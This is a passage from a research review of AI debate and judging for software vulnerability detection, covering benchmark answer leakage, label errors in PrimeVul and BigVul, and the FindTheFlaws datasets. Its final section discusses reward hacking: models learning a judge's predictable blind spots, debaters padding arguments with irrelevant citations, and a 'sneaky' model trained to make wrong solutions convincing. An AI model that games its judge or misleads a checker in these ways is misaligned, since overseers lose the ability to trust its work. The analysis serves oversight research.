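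A full test would also need more claims than most studies use. With 435 pairs and scores like those in the table, an estimate of debate's effect on the value of evidence would have a margin of error of about ten points. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take more than 3,000 pairs, about two thirds of the pairs released in PrimeVul. The test would need fewer pairs if the judge tended to give the same verdicts under all four conditions.

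### Leakage: when the evidence contains the answer

Evidence can also raise a score by revealing the answer. Every vulnerable function in PrimeVul comes from a public fixing commit, which shows the flawed and corrected versions side by side. A debater who finds that commit can label both without analysing either. Looking up the answer is legitimate when the claim is that a project uses a library with a known flaw, because finding the record is the task. But a high score obtained this way doesn't show how well the debate would work on new code.

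The shortcut can raise scores substantially. When Kaniewski and colleagues put the test cases into Vul-RAG's collection, the share of PrimeVul pairs that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B got right rose from 22% to 66%. The two figures may cover different subsets of the pairs, but the increase is much larger than the gains that debate systems report.

Agents that search the web can find test answers without anyone intending it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this with medical and science questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They distinguished three kinds of leak: a search result that points to the test itself, a page with the question or its source, and a page with both the question and the answer.

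On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened a page with the answer for almost a quarter of the questions. After finding a leaked answer, it usually dropped its own reasoning and was right more than 95% of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam set. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The increase was probably this small because the agents would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. The effect on PrimeVul could be larger, since models do badly on it without help and every answer is public.

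Even with the web blocked, a model may reproduce answers from its training data. PrimeVul appeared in 2024, so the training data of current models may include its functions, fixes and CVE descriptions. One sign of this would be that a model can give the CVE number from the function's text alone. Another would be a large drop in accuracy on flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, although newer flaws may also be harder to find.

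Each remedy for leakage has a weakness:

- The experimenter can limit searches by date, but the limit has to fall before the fix and not just before the CVE record. The curl developers fixed their overflow in 2019 and the record appeared in 2023, so a search limited to 2022 would still find the answer. Web pages also change after their stated dates, and a copy of a project may include its later history.
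- Testing on flaws disclosed after the model's training avoids most memorised answers. The more than 100,000 CVE records from 2026 offer plenty of material. But the test set goes out of date with each new model, and nobody has had much time to check its labels. A model may also have seen a fix that developers published quietly before the disclosure, as happened with lcms2.
- A collection of past cases can exclude the test cases. It should exclude everything from the same CVE, because one commit often changes several functions, and any copies of that code in other projects.

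Wang and colleagues also recommend isolated test environments, private or newly generated questions, and published logs of every search and page visit. A program could use such a log from a code debate to flag any visited page that contains the fix or the CVE number. The experimenter could then report the score with and without the cases that involved flagged pages.

### Label errors

The labels in a test set can be wrong. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Zstandard, a compression library. The fixing commit for CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul, an older collection of C and C++ functions, labels all four vulnerable. In a test with an output buffer that was too small, one of the four wrote a byte past the end of the buffer, and its fixed version returned an error instead. The commit only added logging messages to the other three. A judge who correctly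 called those three safe would be marked wrong.

Earlier audits relied on people reading samples of code. Zhang and Chen cite one in which Croft and colleagues found that 20% to 71% of vulnerability labels were inaccurate, depending on the dataset. In their manual check, Risse and colleagues confirmed 39 of 100 functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

Zhang and Chen instead had an agent running on Claude Opus 5.0 test all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. For each one, the agent rebuilt the old version of the software, or at least the function and the code it depends on, and tried to trigger the flaw. If an attack succeeded, the agent repeated it on the fixed version. After a failed attack, the agent could reject the label only if it showed that the attack had reached the disputed code, that its tools could have detected the flaw, and that the source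 code explained why the function was safe. Otherwise the case remained undecided.

| Outcome | BigVul | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw confirmed | 40.5% | 55.7% | 92.2% |
| Label changed to "safe" | 43.4% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 32.3% | 6.2% |
| No usable test | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

PrimeVul's labels are much better than BigVul's. According to Li and colleagues, who built MAVUL, PrimeVul's creators estimated 92% of their labels were accurate. The new result is close but measures something slightly different. Zhang and Chen reviewed a random sample of the agent's decisions without knowing what it had decided, and supported 91 of 100 PrimeVul confirmations. If that rate holds for all the PrimeVul confirmations, about 84% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels have solid evidence. Debate systems get far fewer than 84% of pairs right, so wrong labels can't explain most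 of their failures.

A confirmation means that the function has a defect, but it may not be the defect in the CVE record, and an attacker may not be able to reach it. This partly explains why the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on only 71 of 92 BigVul functions. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent had triggered a defect in a function that the human reviewers called secure. The two human audits reached different verdicts about as often on the functions they both covered.

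A confirmation also doesn't show that the fix worked. If the defect remains in the "fixed" version, a judge who flags both versions is right but is scored as wrong on the pair. Zhang and Chen audited only the functions labelled vulnerable, so the error rate for the fixed functions in the PrimeVul pairs remains unknown.

Label errors can make a detector look better than it is. LineVul, a small trained model, had an F1 score of 0.86 on BigVul's original labels. When Zhang and Chen rescored it on the corrected dataset, its F1 fell to 0.59, and retraining raised it only to 0.66. Some of the fall may come from removing undecided cases and duplicates, but the model had probably also learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes.

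Some functions cannot be judged because the dataset leaves out necessary code. One BigVul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the flaw is in the missing part. Other entries include the whole function but not the code around it. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports that many PrimeVul samples lacked enough context for a reliable verdict. It uses a model to assess whether the context is sufficient and list any missing functions, and people check the result. JitVul, a dataset based on PrimeVul, adds the functions that call the disputed one and those it calls, but Li and colleagues found that some of these were still missing.

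Better labels are not unreasonably expensive. Zhang and Chen's audit cost about $60,000, or $1.67 per function. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, CleanVul, in which a model rates from 0 to 4 how likely each change is to fix a vulnerability. This can filter out test updates and tidying, but it relies on the model's reading of the code, whereas VulValidate also runs the code.

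### FindTheFlaws: right verdicts for wrong reasons

Even accurate labels can't show whether a critic found the real problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for testing this in research on debate and critique. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and marked or described errors in most of the flawed ones.

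The programming dataset, Python650, contains 1,266 usable samples. Many include an argument for or against a proposed program, and experts explained what was wrong with the faulty arguments. Models can therefore be tested on whether they can tell if an argument is right about the program and identify the mistake if it isn't. The best models on these tests, all from 2024 and 2025, had an F1 score of 0.97 for judging the arguments but identified the mistake in only 77% of the faulty ones. Individual human experts scored 0.89 and 60%.

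The hardest samples are arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, such as calling a faulty program faulty but blaming a harmless line. The best model identified the mistake in 40% of these, and human experts in 26%. These samples are hard partly because experts often disagree about how to describe an error. A Claude model judged whether each answer matched the expert's, which may have favoured some descriptions over others.

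Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that many of the flaws are artificial, because people or models introduced them on purpose. A debater trained to win might make different mistakes. The Python650 programs also solve short, self-contained problems, so the dataset can test whether a judge recognises a bad argument, but not whether the judge can find a missing check elsewhere in a large project.

### Using verdicts to train a model

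Developers can use a judge's verdicts as rewards. A model writes many programs, the judge approves or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the approved ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong approvals do more harm here than wrong rejections. A wrong approval trains the model to produce flawed work, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

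This argument depends on the errors being predictable. Suppose 90% of carefully written programs are correct, compared with 60% of carelessly written ones. If the judge approves a random 30% of the wrong programs and rejects a random 10% of the correct ones, it approves 84% of the careful programs and 66% of the careless ones. The model still has a reason to be careful, although the gap is 18 points instead of the 30 it would be with a perfect judge. Swapping the two error rates leaves the gap at 18 points, because random errors of either kind shrink it equally.

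Predictable errors are different because the model can adapt to them. If the judge always approves code that leaves length checks to its callers, the model can learn to write such code every time for full reward. If the judge always rejects one safe way of copying text, the model can switch to another, so a wrong rejection does serious harm mainly when a problem has only one good solution.

Where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, it mainly reduced wrong approvals. They did not train a model on these verdicts, and they caution that better labels don't guarantee a better model. Rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts but might still be useful in training.

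Rewarding debaters for every genuine quotation could also encourage them to add quotations that have nothing to do with their claims. In the `store` example, a defender could write "every caller checks the length" and cite the line that declares the 64-byte buffer. A program that checks quotations would accept this, because the line exists. The reward should therefore depend on whether the line supports the claim and whether the claim matters to the verdict. One way to test whether the claim matters is to remove the citation and see if the verdict changes, though an irrelevant line can also sway a judge.

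Using another model to check the citations may introduce that model's own bias. AEGIS's auditor, for example, often rejected correct arguments that a protection was missing. If developers rewarded debaters for satisfying this auditor, accusers might learn to stop reporting missing protections.

Several experiments have trained models on related rewards or examples. VulTrial's developers trained its roles on outputs that led to the correct label, so bad arguments for the right label could have entered the training data. The 2024 self-play study trained debaters to win a judge's verdict, but the questions were about stories. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, and a "sneaky" version to make wrong solutions convincing. None of these three experiments rewarded debaters for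 verified evidence about code, and AEGIS and CLEAR didn't train their debaters. None of these five projects can therefore show whether such a reward would make debates about code more accurate.

Zhang and Chen's dataset could support such an experiment. It contains 15,890 distinct vulnerable functions, with saved inputs or test programs that trigger their defects. After excluding cases where the defect survived the fix, developers could reward an accuser only when its own test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. Rewarding a defender would be harder, because a test that finds no failure doesn't prove the code is safe.
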